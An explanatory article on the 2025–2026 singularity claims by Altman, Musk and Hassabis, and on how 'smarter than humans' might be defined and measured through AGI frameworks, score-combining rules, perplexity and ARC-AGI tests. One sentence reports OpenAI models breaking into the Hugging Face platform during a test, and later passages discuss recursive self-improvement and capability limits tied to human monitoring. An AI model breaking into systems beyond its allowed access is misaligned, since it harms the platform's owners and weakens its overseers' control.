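# Whether AI has surpassed human intelligence on every measure, and the dispute over a singularity

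## The claim, who makes it and what it asserts

In 2025 and 2026 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies declared that AI is already smarter than people in many ways, and that a "singularity" has begun or is about to. A singularity is a supposed turning point at which AI-driven change outruns human prediction or control, though writers define it in incompatible ways. Most of the declarations come from three people: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and founded the AI company xAI; and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker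 Nvidia dismissed the talk of a singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

### The terms and the systems

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its makers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The University of Sydney explains that the network is "frozen in time" by the time anyone uses it, meaning that its numbers no longer change. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can search the web, write and run code or operate other programs, look at the result, and carry on until the task is done. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and sometimes with people.

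Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities, though definitions differ on which people and which abilities. Hassabis's definition requires every cognitive capability that humans have, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every cognitive activity. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI, with little or no human work. If that process ran fast enough, it might cause an "intelligence explosion", a very steep rise in capability.

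The strongest systems of December 2026 do some work that very few people could do. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that models at Anthropic and OpenAI have separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of the cryptography that protects the internet. By the summer, OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Agents also write large programs. In May, Google showed a product building a computer operating system for less than $1,000, a job that once took teams of engineers months, according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Altman points to start-ups in which two or three founders direct a large fleet of agents. Yet Hassabis told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology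 (MIT) on 3 December that models still make mistakes on basic questions. He added that they cannot pose an original conjecture on the level of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a different skill from proving one; his remarks appear in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). Models also do not keep learning from their work once training ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

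### The statements in order

The current run of statements begins in June 2025 with *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on Altman's personal blog. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is the field's word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself (Fortune, 2025). The rest of the essay is milder. Altman claimed that AI systems were "smarter than people in many ways", which is a weaker claim than that they were smarter in every way. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. He thought the singularity "happens bit by bit", with each wonder becoming routine before the next one arrives.

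Musk said flatly in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity, earlier than some accounts suggest. The Week puts his announcement "a few weeks before" a remark that Altman made in July 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, dates it to January in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, finds looser versions as far back as 2017, and treats Altman as the imitator. Pa Rock's Ramble (2026) dates the post "We have entered the Singularity" to 4 January. A personal blog is thin evidence for a date, but LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported on 7 January that Musk had said almost the same thing on a podcast, just as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) also quotes "2026 is the year of the Singularity" from early in the year.

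Musk's description of the singularity changed within the month. On the podcast he described it as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. At the World Economic Forum in Davos a couple of weeks later, he was still forecasting AI "smarter than any human" for the end of 2026 or for 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). Hassabis, also in Davos, called Musk's claim "very premature". On 31 January Musk reduced his claim to "the very early stages of the singularity", in a comment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Fortune (2026) covered.

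Four months after that rebuke, Hassabis used the word himself. He closed Google's annual developer conference on 19 May by saying that people would one day look back and realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted by Reece (2026). Many headlines gave the line as "We're at the foothills", which omits the idea of looking back. The line was deliberate; he told Albergotti that his team had "debated it back and forth". He also told Albergotti that the singularity "means the era that we're in". At Stanford the same week, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), he defined it slightly differently, as the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year. By the first definition the singularity has already arrived, while by the second it is mostly still ahead, which fits the image of foothills better.

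Altman's second statement came on the *Relentless* podcast, released on 25 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) transcribes his words as "We're now, like, in the singularity." He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Musk had joined in by 27 July, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Axios gives the fuller text of his post: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Musk's post came within days of Altman's remark, but the original claim was by then more than six months old.

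On 22 November Musk dropped the qualifier, writing in a reply on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." A blog post by Mark (2026), *Elon Musk*, and a forum repost of a news item by srmanuel (2026), *Welcome to the Singularity*, both give this wording, though neither is a strong source. According to the repost, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" that day about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, which suggests he uses the phrase loosely.

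The other two men spoke in December. Hassabis, who had by then handed over the daily running of DeepMind and become its chairman, was still talking of foothills at MIT on 3 December, with AGI perhaps a few years off. On 6 December, Altman said on a podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the San Francisco crowd was right and that "we are on the eve of the singularity". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Altman was describing the next generation of models, which he expects to invent things nobody could invent before, from new chips to, maybe, space elevators.

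Taken literally, Altman's three statements put the same event in the past, then in the present, then in the future. The first two could be consistent, since a traveller crosses a black hole's event horizon before reaching the singularity inside, so "past the event horizon" in 2025 and "in the singularity" in July 2026 could describe one journey. Being "on the eve of" it five months later is harder to reconcile with them. Perhaps Altman meant current models in July and their successors in December, and so used one word for two events. Or perhaps he still believes, as he did in 2025, that the singularity arrives gradually and has no first day, so "in" and "on the eve of" both loosely describe a gradual change. On either reading, nothing that anyone could have observed between July and December would have shown one remark true and the other false. It is also odd that the more cautious remark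 came second, since the models had become stronger in the meantime.

Marcus objects that none of these executives has defined the term. That is mostly fair, but a little unfair to Hassabis, and Marcus himself grants that "foothills" is the safer claim. He also thinks that making outlandish claims is part of a chief executive's job, and there is some evidence for this. Musk repeated his January claim as his company was raising billions, and Electrek lists his earlier forecasts of AGI, including one for 2025 that failed. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the public may detect "ulterior motives", such as fundraising, in some of the industry's messaging. But self-interest is not enough reason to dismiss the claims. In the December conversation, Altman also called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, a conclusion he said he regretted as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", which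 is hard to read as a plain sales pitch. The executives also see unreleased models before almost anyone else, so their claims are a reason to examine the evidence, though a poor substitute for it.

### Four claims under one word

The coverage of the July podcast shows how easily different assertions run together. ABC News reported Altman as saying that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. The video page of its sister programme, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), presented the same sentence as a claim about AI overtaking people. Those are different claims, and at least four are in play:

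1. AI beats people on some measures.
2. AI beats people on all measures.
3. AI can do most paid work at least as well as the people who now do it.
4. AI progress now feeds on itself.

Showing that AI beats people on some measures takes only one fair comparison, with the same tasks and a stated group of people working under stated conditions. By that standard, the claim has been true for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the chess match left him more impressed by Kasparov, who could hold his own against the machine and also speak five languages and drive a car. Musk's "superhuman at many things" and Altman's "smarter than people in many ways" are claims of this kind, and both are true. The number of measures on which AI beats people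 and the importance of those measures have changed since 1997, but establishing that takes counting and judgement.

No list of successes can prove that AI surpasses humans on every measure, and one clear failure would disprove it. Musk's claim of "unequivocal" superintelligence comes close to this, although superintelligence as usually defined requires AI to surpass humans only in *almost* every cognitive activity, so a defender can dismiss a few silly mistakes. Testing the claim about all measures means looking for failures and then arguing about whether they are narrow quirks or signs of something missing. Marcus keeps a list of ten feats that AI as good as the best human should manage, and counted no more than two achieved. He made that count in the weeks after Altman's podcast, before the cryptographic discoveries of the autumn, so it needs redoing. More recently, in December, Hassabis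 complained that models lack consistency and originality, though he has every reason to be impressed by them. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney question the comparison itself, denying that there is a "single ladder" for people and machines to climb. If they are right, "smarter than humans" is meaningless unless the speaker names a measure.

Many listeners infer from the statements above that AI can do most paid work, though that claim isn't explicit in any of them. The best evidence would come from experts grading whole pieces of professional work without knowing whether AI or a person did them. The pieces should be whole because, as Hassabis pointed out in Davos, an agent that is good at 95% of a task still needs a person standing by for the rest. Records of what employers actually hand over to AI provide less direct evidence. Marcus cites companies that cut staff,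 giving AI as the reason, and then quietly rehired. That may show that the systems fell short, and *The Wall Street Journal*, which he quotes, does mention AI's limitations. But it also mentions costs, and a firm can fail to use a capable tool because it has not reorganised its work. The answer also depends on whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages.

The claim that AI progress feeds on itself has weak, strong and intermediate versions. In the weak version, AI tools help the people who build the next AI. Altman claimed this much in 2025 and hardly anyone disputes it, but engineers have long used computers to design better computers. In the strong version, the loop runs with little or no human work. Axios reported in August that the industry had not reached this point, since people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing. Altman himself, in December,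 described "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, as a button that nobody had yet pushed. The intermediate version, in which each generation of AI makes the next one arrive sooner than it otherwise would, is the one worth testing. Testing it means measuring the speed of AI research with and without AI's help, and finding out which steps still depend on people. The University of Sydney objects that a network frozen after training cannot make itself smarter. This is correct about a single model, but in the loop that Altman described, each model helps to build its successor and does not have to alter itself.

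The four claims are connected. A system that beats people on every measure also beats them on some. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument linking superiority at every task to self-improvement. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity would also design better machines than people can. But a system could speed up its own development without surpassing people at everything, because AI research draws on a limited set of skills, largely coding, mathematics and running experiments. It could excel at those and still fail at things any adult finds easy.

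## What "smarter than humans" can mean and how each version is measured

Checking whether a machine is "smarter than humans" requires settling which people it has to beat, at which tasks, under what conditions, and how to combine many results into one verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the ordinary phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves the people, the tasks and the conditions open. Combining results becomes a problem as soon as there are two tasks and the machine wins only one.

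Whether AI is smarter than humans can depend entirely on which humans it is compared with. The median adult cannot write a working computer program, so AI passed that bar in programming years ago. An expert programmer sets a higher bar, and the best programmer alive a higher one still. Humanity as a whole is a different kind of standard, because it includes libraries, laboratories and people who correct each other's mistakes. A machine could be better at proving theorems than any single mathematician and still discover less in a decade than all mathematicians together. Some comparisons use "the best human at everything", a composite of thousands of specialists that would outperform every actual person. This standard makes some sense because a government or a large firm can hire the specialists, but a machine that fails it may still be more capable than any individual.

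The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. AI is far ahead on university examinations but may not be on remembering a conversation from several days earlier. Test conditions are a subtler problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), proposes giving people and machines the same instructions, response format and access to tools. But an AI system comes with a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The paper recommends testing the whole system, harness included, because that is what people will use. It acknowledges the awkward consequence that a better harness makes the same model count as more intelligent.

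### Definitions that do not start from people

The most general definition avoids the choice of people entirely. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set it out in 2007 in a paper called *Universal Intelligence*. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the idea into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over all computable environments μ

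Here π is an agent, which can be anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment μ is a program that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, and the rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment on some fixed reference computer. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth. Simple environments get much more weight than complicated ones, but every computable environment gets some. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments.

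No computer can work this number out, mainly because of K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for the job, one has to rule out every shorter program, and some of those may run for a very long time without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Finding a short program sets an upper limit on K but not a lower one. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, though researchers could handle that by stopping it early. They can estimate a score by sampling small environments, but the estimate depends on the sample and the reference computer, which are also human choices.

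The definition still helps in assessing the claim that AI beats people on every measure. If the measures include every computable environment, the claim is false for any computer program. For each program, one can construct an environment that uses a copy of it to predict its next action and rewards every action except that one. The program earns nothing there, while a person choosing actions by coin toss earns something. "Every measure" can therefore only mean every measure on a list that someone has chosen. Υ is a weighted sum, so success in one environment can make up for failure in another, and an agent could have a higher Υ than any person and still lose to a child in some environments.

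François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to something that all such scores share: they measure skill, and skill can come from almost anywhere. Deep Blue's skill at chess came from its engineers' knowledge and from enormous amounts of calculation, and none of it helped with draughts. Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Stripped of its technical apparatus, the formula is an average, over a range of tasks, of this ratio:

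difficulty of the generalisation achieved ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. Their skill is equal, but Chollet's ratio is far higher for the player who needed ten hands. A player's ratio also falls if a designer built the rules of good play into that player beforehand. To keep the comparison with people fair, Chollet proposed tests that rely only on knowledge humans have from birth or early childhood, such as simple counting, elementary geometry and the idea that objects persist. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are an attempt at such tests, using puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from a few examples.

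Measuring intelligence as skill gained relative to experience has a weak point, which is deciding what counts as experience. A language model has read more text than anyone could in thousands of lifetimes. If all of that counts, the model is a very slow learner, however well it scores, but if only the examples in the test count, it may learn as quickly as a person or more quickly. Defenders of the models can reply that people also start with an advantage the measure leaves out, since the brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years. I don't think anyone has settled how to account for either head start.

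### Scores that compare a machine with people

Psychologists have spent a century building tests that break human ability into parts, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies that work to machines. Gary Marcus, the critic of Altman and Musk, is one of its 33 authors. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Most modern intelligence tests are based on this theory. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 points, and a score of 100 signifies AGI.

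| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The result is a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. The scoring partly hides the strongest abilities, because a model that does mathematics better than any well-educated adult still gets only 10 points for it. The models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they did not keep what they learned from one session to the next. Both models are old by now, and their totals don't measure the systems of December 2026.

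Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight abilities equally, which gives priority to breadth, but an employer might value reasoning more than speed at simple tasks. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they deliberately avoid comparing the machine with the pooled knowledge of all educated people. Their score measures how much of an ordinary educated person's mental ability a machine has, and they do not offer it as a forecast of which jobs the machine could do.

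Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels and rates systems on both performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and the higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally outperforming everyone. For English writing, "skilled" adults are those who are literate and fluent in English, not the whole world's population. A chess program can rank near the top as a narrow system without qualifying for any level as a general one. A general system has to reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be assigned it, so even a "Competent AGI" may do some things badly. Aguilera Briones notes that the framework rated frontier language models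 as "Emerging" and that no public system had reached "Competent", but this assessment predates the current models.

The 2023 ladder did not come with a set of tests. Burnell and colleagues, with Legg and Morris among them, proposed in March 2026 how to supply one. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these at once. The protocol then has three steps:

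1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training, and have an independent party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

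A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample on each one. At the 99th percentile in all ten, it matches almost everyone in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the top scorer instead, but the highest score depends heavily on who is in the sample, which makes its uncertainty hard to estimate.

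The median bar is hard to clear because half the sample falls below it on any one faculty, and few people exceed it on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven, assuming normally distributed scores. A machine could therefore fail the median test while having a better-balanced profile than most of the people it was compared with. In any single field, the 99th percentile is a lower bar than it sounds. In a country with 50 million adults who finished secondary school, half a million are in the top 1% at problem solving, and very few of them could do research mathematics. Burnell and colleagues recognise this limit and ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a top score.

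The protocol is so far only a design, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The paper also reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have been trained on the answers. Randomness adds further error, because the same system can succeed at a complicated task on one attempt and fail on the next.

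### The economic definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by the work it can do rather than by its mental faculties, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Burnell and colleagues, the first paper to use the term, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, also defined AGI by what it could take over, requiring systems to be usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

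In OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that only works with an expert at its side. "Outperform" leaves it unclear whether a machine that does equally good work at a tenth of the price has outperformed anyone. The charter does not specify a unit for "most". "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out, so a machine with every mental ability but no body could score 100 on their scale and fail to meet OpenAI's definition. Conversely, a system with poor long-term memory would score below 100 but might do most paid work if firms reorganised the work around that weakness.

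The word "valuable" also creates a problem, because when a machine learns to do a job very cheaply, people stop paying much for that job and its share of the economy shrinks. If "most" means most of the work people pay for at any given time, AI could take over one occupation after another while the remaining human work kept rising in relative value. Fixing the list of work at a starting date would avoid this, but the charter doesn't give one. Some surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, which Aguilera Briones describes as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

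### How the combining rule decides the verdict

Suppose ten domains each have a human score of 100, and a system scores 300 in nine of them and 20 in the tenth. Whether it is "smarter than humans" depends on how the scores are combined. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 300 + 20) ÷ 10 = 272. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 229, and the minimum is 20.

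Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places these rules in one family, the generalised means:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

The s values are the domain scores, n is the number of domains, and p determines how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity. The table applies these rules to the example twice, once with the original scores and once with every score capped at the human level of 100.

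| Combining rule | Uncapped | Capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 272 | 92 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 229 | 85 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 125 | 71 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 20 | 20 |

Only the minimum score tests the claim that AI beats people on all measures. That claim requires the lowest score to be above 100, and here it is 20. The uncapped means all put the system ahead of people, even the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. They support a different claim, that the system is better overall under a particular way of trading one ability against another. Capping the scores puts the system behind people on the same test results, because a very high score in mathematics can no longer offset a low score elsewhere. The percentile ranks in DeepMind's protocol have a similar effect, since nobody can outperform more than 100% of a sample.

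Fourati's complaint about Hendrycks and colleagues is that their arithmetic mean lets a system appear general while lacking something essential. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning, and engineers know that the weakest component often limits a whole machine. So he computes the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 57%, which is what its domain scores add up to.)

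Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean hides the zero for memory, and his curve shows how much a verdict depends on p. The 24% figure deserves less trust. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive constant, and the result depends on which constant he chooses. With GPT-5's published scores, a floor of one millionth of the full scale gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while a floor of one hundredth gives about 39%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish between those two floors, so the choice is arbitrary, and this makes the 24% partly arbitrary too. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on some hard reasoning tests, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident.

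Judging a system by its lowest score also has a weakness, because failing a single test is enough to fail overall. Dividing abilities into narrower domains creates more ways to fail. For example, a system may pass on "memory" as a whole but fail on remembering melodies. DeepMind's protocol does not let a strong faculty make up for a weak one, but it has to combine many tasks into a score for each faculty. The simplest method it describes is averaging, which can hide a low result on one task. Anyone who says that AI wins on "every measure" should therefore list the measures and say how finely they are divided.

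### Perplexity as a common yardstick

All these methods need many tasks and a panel of people. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a single number that needs neither. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argued that AI developers should use it to compare their models (Pachocki, 2026).

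Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

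log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | all the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one quarter, that token contributes 1.39. If the average over a whole text is 1.39, the model's perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

The case for treating text prediction as a sign of intelligence is that predicting well takes more than grammar. For example, keeping track of what a program is doing helps in predicting its next line. Prediction is also equivalent to compression, because a good predictor can be used to store likely text in very few bits. Pachocki believes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large body of data.

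OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained, from GPT-3.5 onward. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity itself rose from roughly 2% to roughly 14%. The unreleased model at the end of OpenAI's chart has an even lower log-perplexity, but Cotra and Denain left it out of their fit.

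The slow stretch is the best evidence against using perplexity alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the perplexity chart, though almost three years separate them. Yet GPT-5, released in that period, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the psychometric scale. This gain doesn't appear on the chart because OpenAI measured base models, which have been through pretraining (learning to predict text) but not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises solving problems and its makers reward success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

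Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each company cuts text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a passage equally well as a whole, with negative logarithms that add up to 100 for both. If one model's tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other's divides it into 80 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.25, and it wrongly looks worse. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, and the newer tokenizer produces longer tokens, the change accounts for some of the flat stretch.

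Another concern is that the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. The chart therefore shows how well models predict one company's software, and other developers cannot repeat the test without that private code. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out data, meaning text kept out of training, is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase describes as doubtful but possible. More measurements on other text would help settle the question.

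According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki himself named several of the difficulties. One is that nobody knows how close models are to the lowest achievable perplexity, which is above the theoretical minimum of 1 because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. Another is that a perplexity value doesn't translate into a list of things a model can do. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

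Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing his company's curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. That distinction seems right, because a measure can be informative while nobody has a reason to cheat and become much less informative once a limit depends on it.

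The most important result for comparing models with people comes from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). Sixty people were given passages from the web and guessed one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, did better than every person. Practice hardly helped. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

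That gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so part of it came from the awkwardness of tokens, or perhaps from the models' knowledge of rare names. Perplexity also measures something slightly different from guessing the single most likely token. People cannot write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people judged which of two candidates was the real continuation and how confident they were. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated a human perplexity that was worse than that of the smallest version of GPT-2, a model released in 2019. The estimate is rough because it covers only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities, which would make them look worse at prediction than they are.

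By OpenAI's measure, AI overtook people by 2019, with a model that wrote far less coherently than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that both can be true because a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor must assign accurate probabilities to all of them, including details of spelling, style and trivia that no reader would care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that better prediction does not rule out poor planning, and that the models' wider general knowledge may explain the result. It therefore cautions against reading the experiment as a victory for machine intelligence. It also gives reason for caution about perplexity, which can rank models, but surpassing people on it did not mean that models had become as capable as people.

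On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under the proposal the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI recommends perplexity as the measure and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

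The analogy between IQ and perplexity is weaker than it looks. An IQ score is a position among people, with the average set at 100, whereas perplexity has no built-in human average, and the one that Shlegeris and colleagues estimated doesn't work as a safety threshold. OpenAI's statement gives no number for the first limit, tying it instead to whether people can still monitor what the models do, and leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Monitoring is a sensible concern, but it depends on people's ability to oversee a system and could fail at any level of perplexity. Until someone establishes how the two are related, "this much smarter than people" can't be expressed as a perplexity value.

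### One system, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under a capability ontology, which defines a series of levels like DeepMind's, under the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, and under Chollet's skill-acquisition approach. The result was indeterminate under the economic definition, because nobody had supplied evidence that the systems could replace human labour. People who hold what the study calls the deflationary position would decline to rule on the claim, because they don't think "AGI" is a term fit for a yes-or-no ruling.

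Much of the claim's appeal comes from pairing a condition that is easy to satisfy, "many cognitive tasks", with the term "well-educated adult", which suggests the full range of an educated person's abilities. The claim never tests that range. The DAF-AGI framework rates definitions on five criteria, then audits who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. If a company profits from a verdict, someone else should certify it. Aguilera Briones also argues that more evidence about AI will not end the disagreement by itself, because the definitions reflect different views about which achievements matter.

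A single author chose the definitions, sorted them into families, scored them and ran the demonstration, and the paper says it has not validated the framework. Other people applying the same criteria might score the definitions differently. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 sources, and some of it is out of date. For skill acquisition, the study cites a best competition entry of 24% on ARC-AGI puzzles in 2025, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on the later ARC-AGI-3. That could change the result from a fail to a pass, if one accepts the score without accounting for everything the model read beforehand. The psychometric result also needs retesting, especially for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

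## Tests that compare AI systems with people

GPT-6 Astra scored its 99.9% on a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the ARC-AGI tests, also had people play the same games, and has published how it recruited them, what it paid them and how they did. The foundation believes its study of human players is the largest for any AI benchmark. Even so, the human side of the comparison is less reliable than the percentages make it look.

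### A game without instructions

The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that the largest shape moves to the centre. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They need about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, which was released in March 2025 and often combines several rules.

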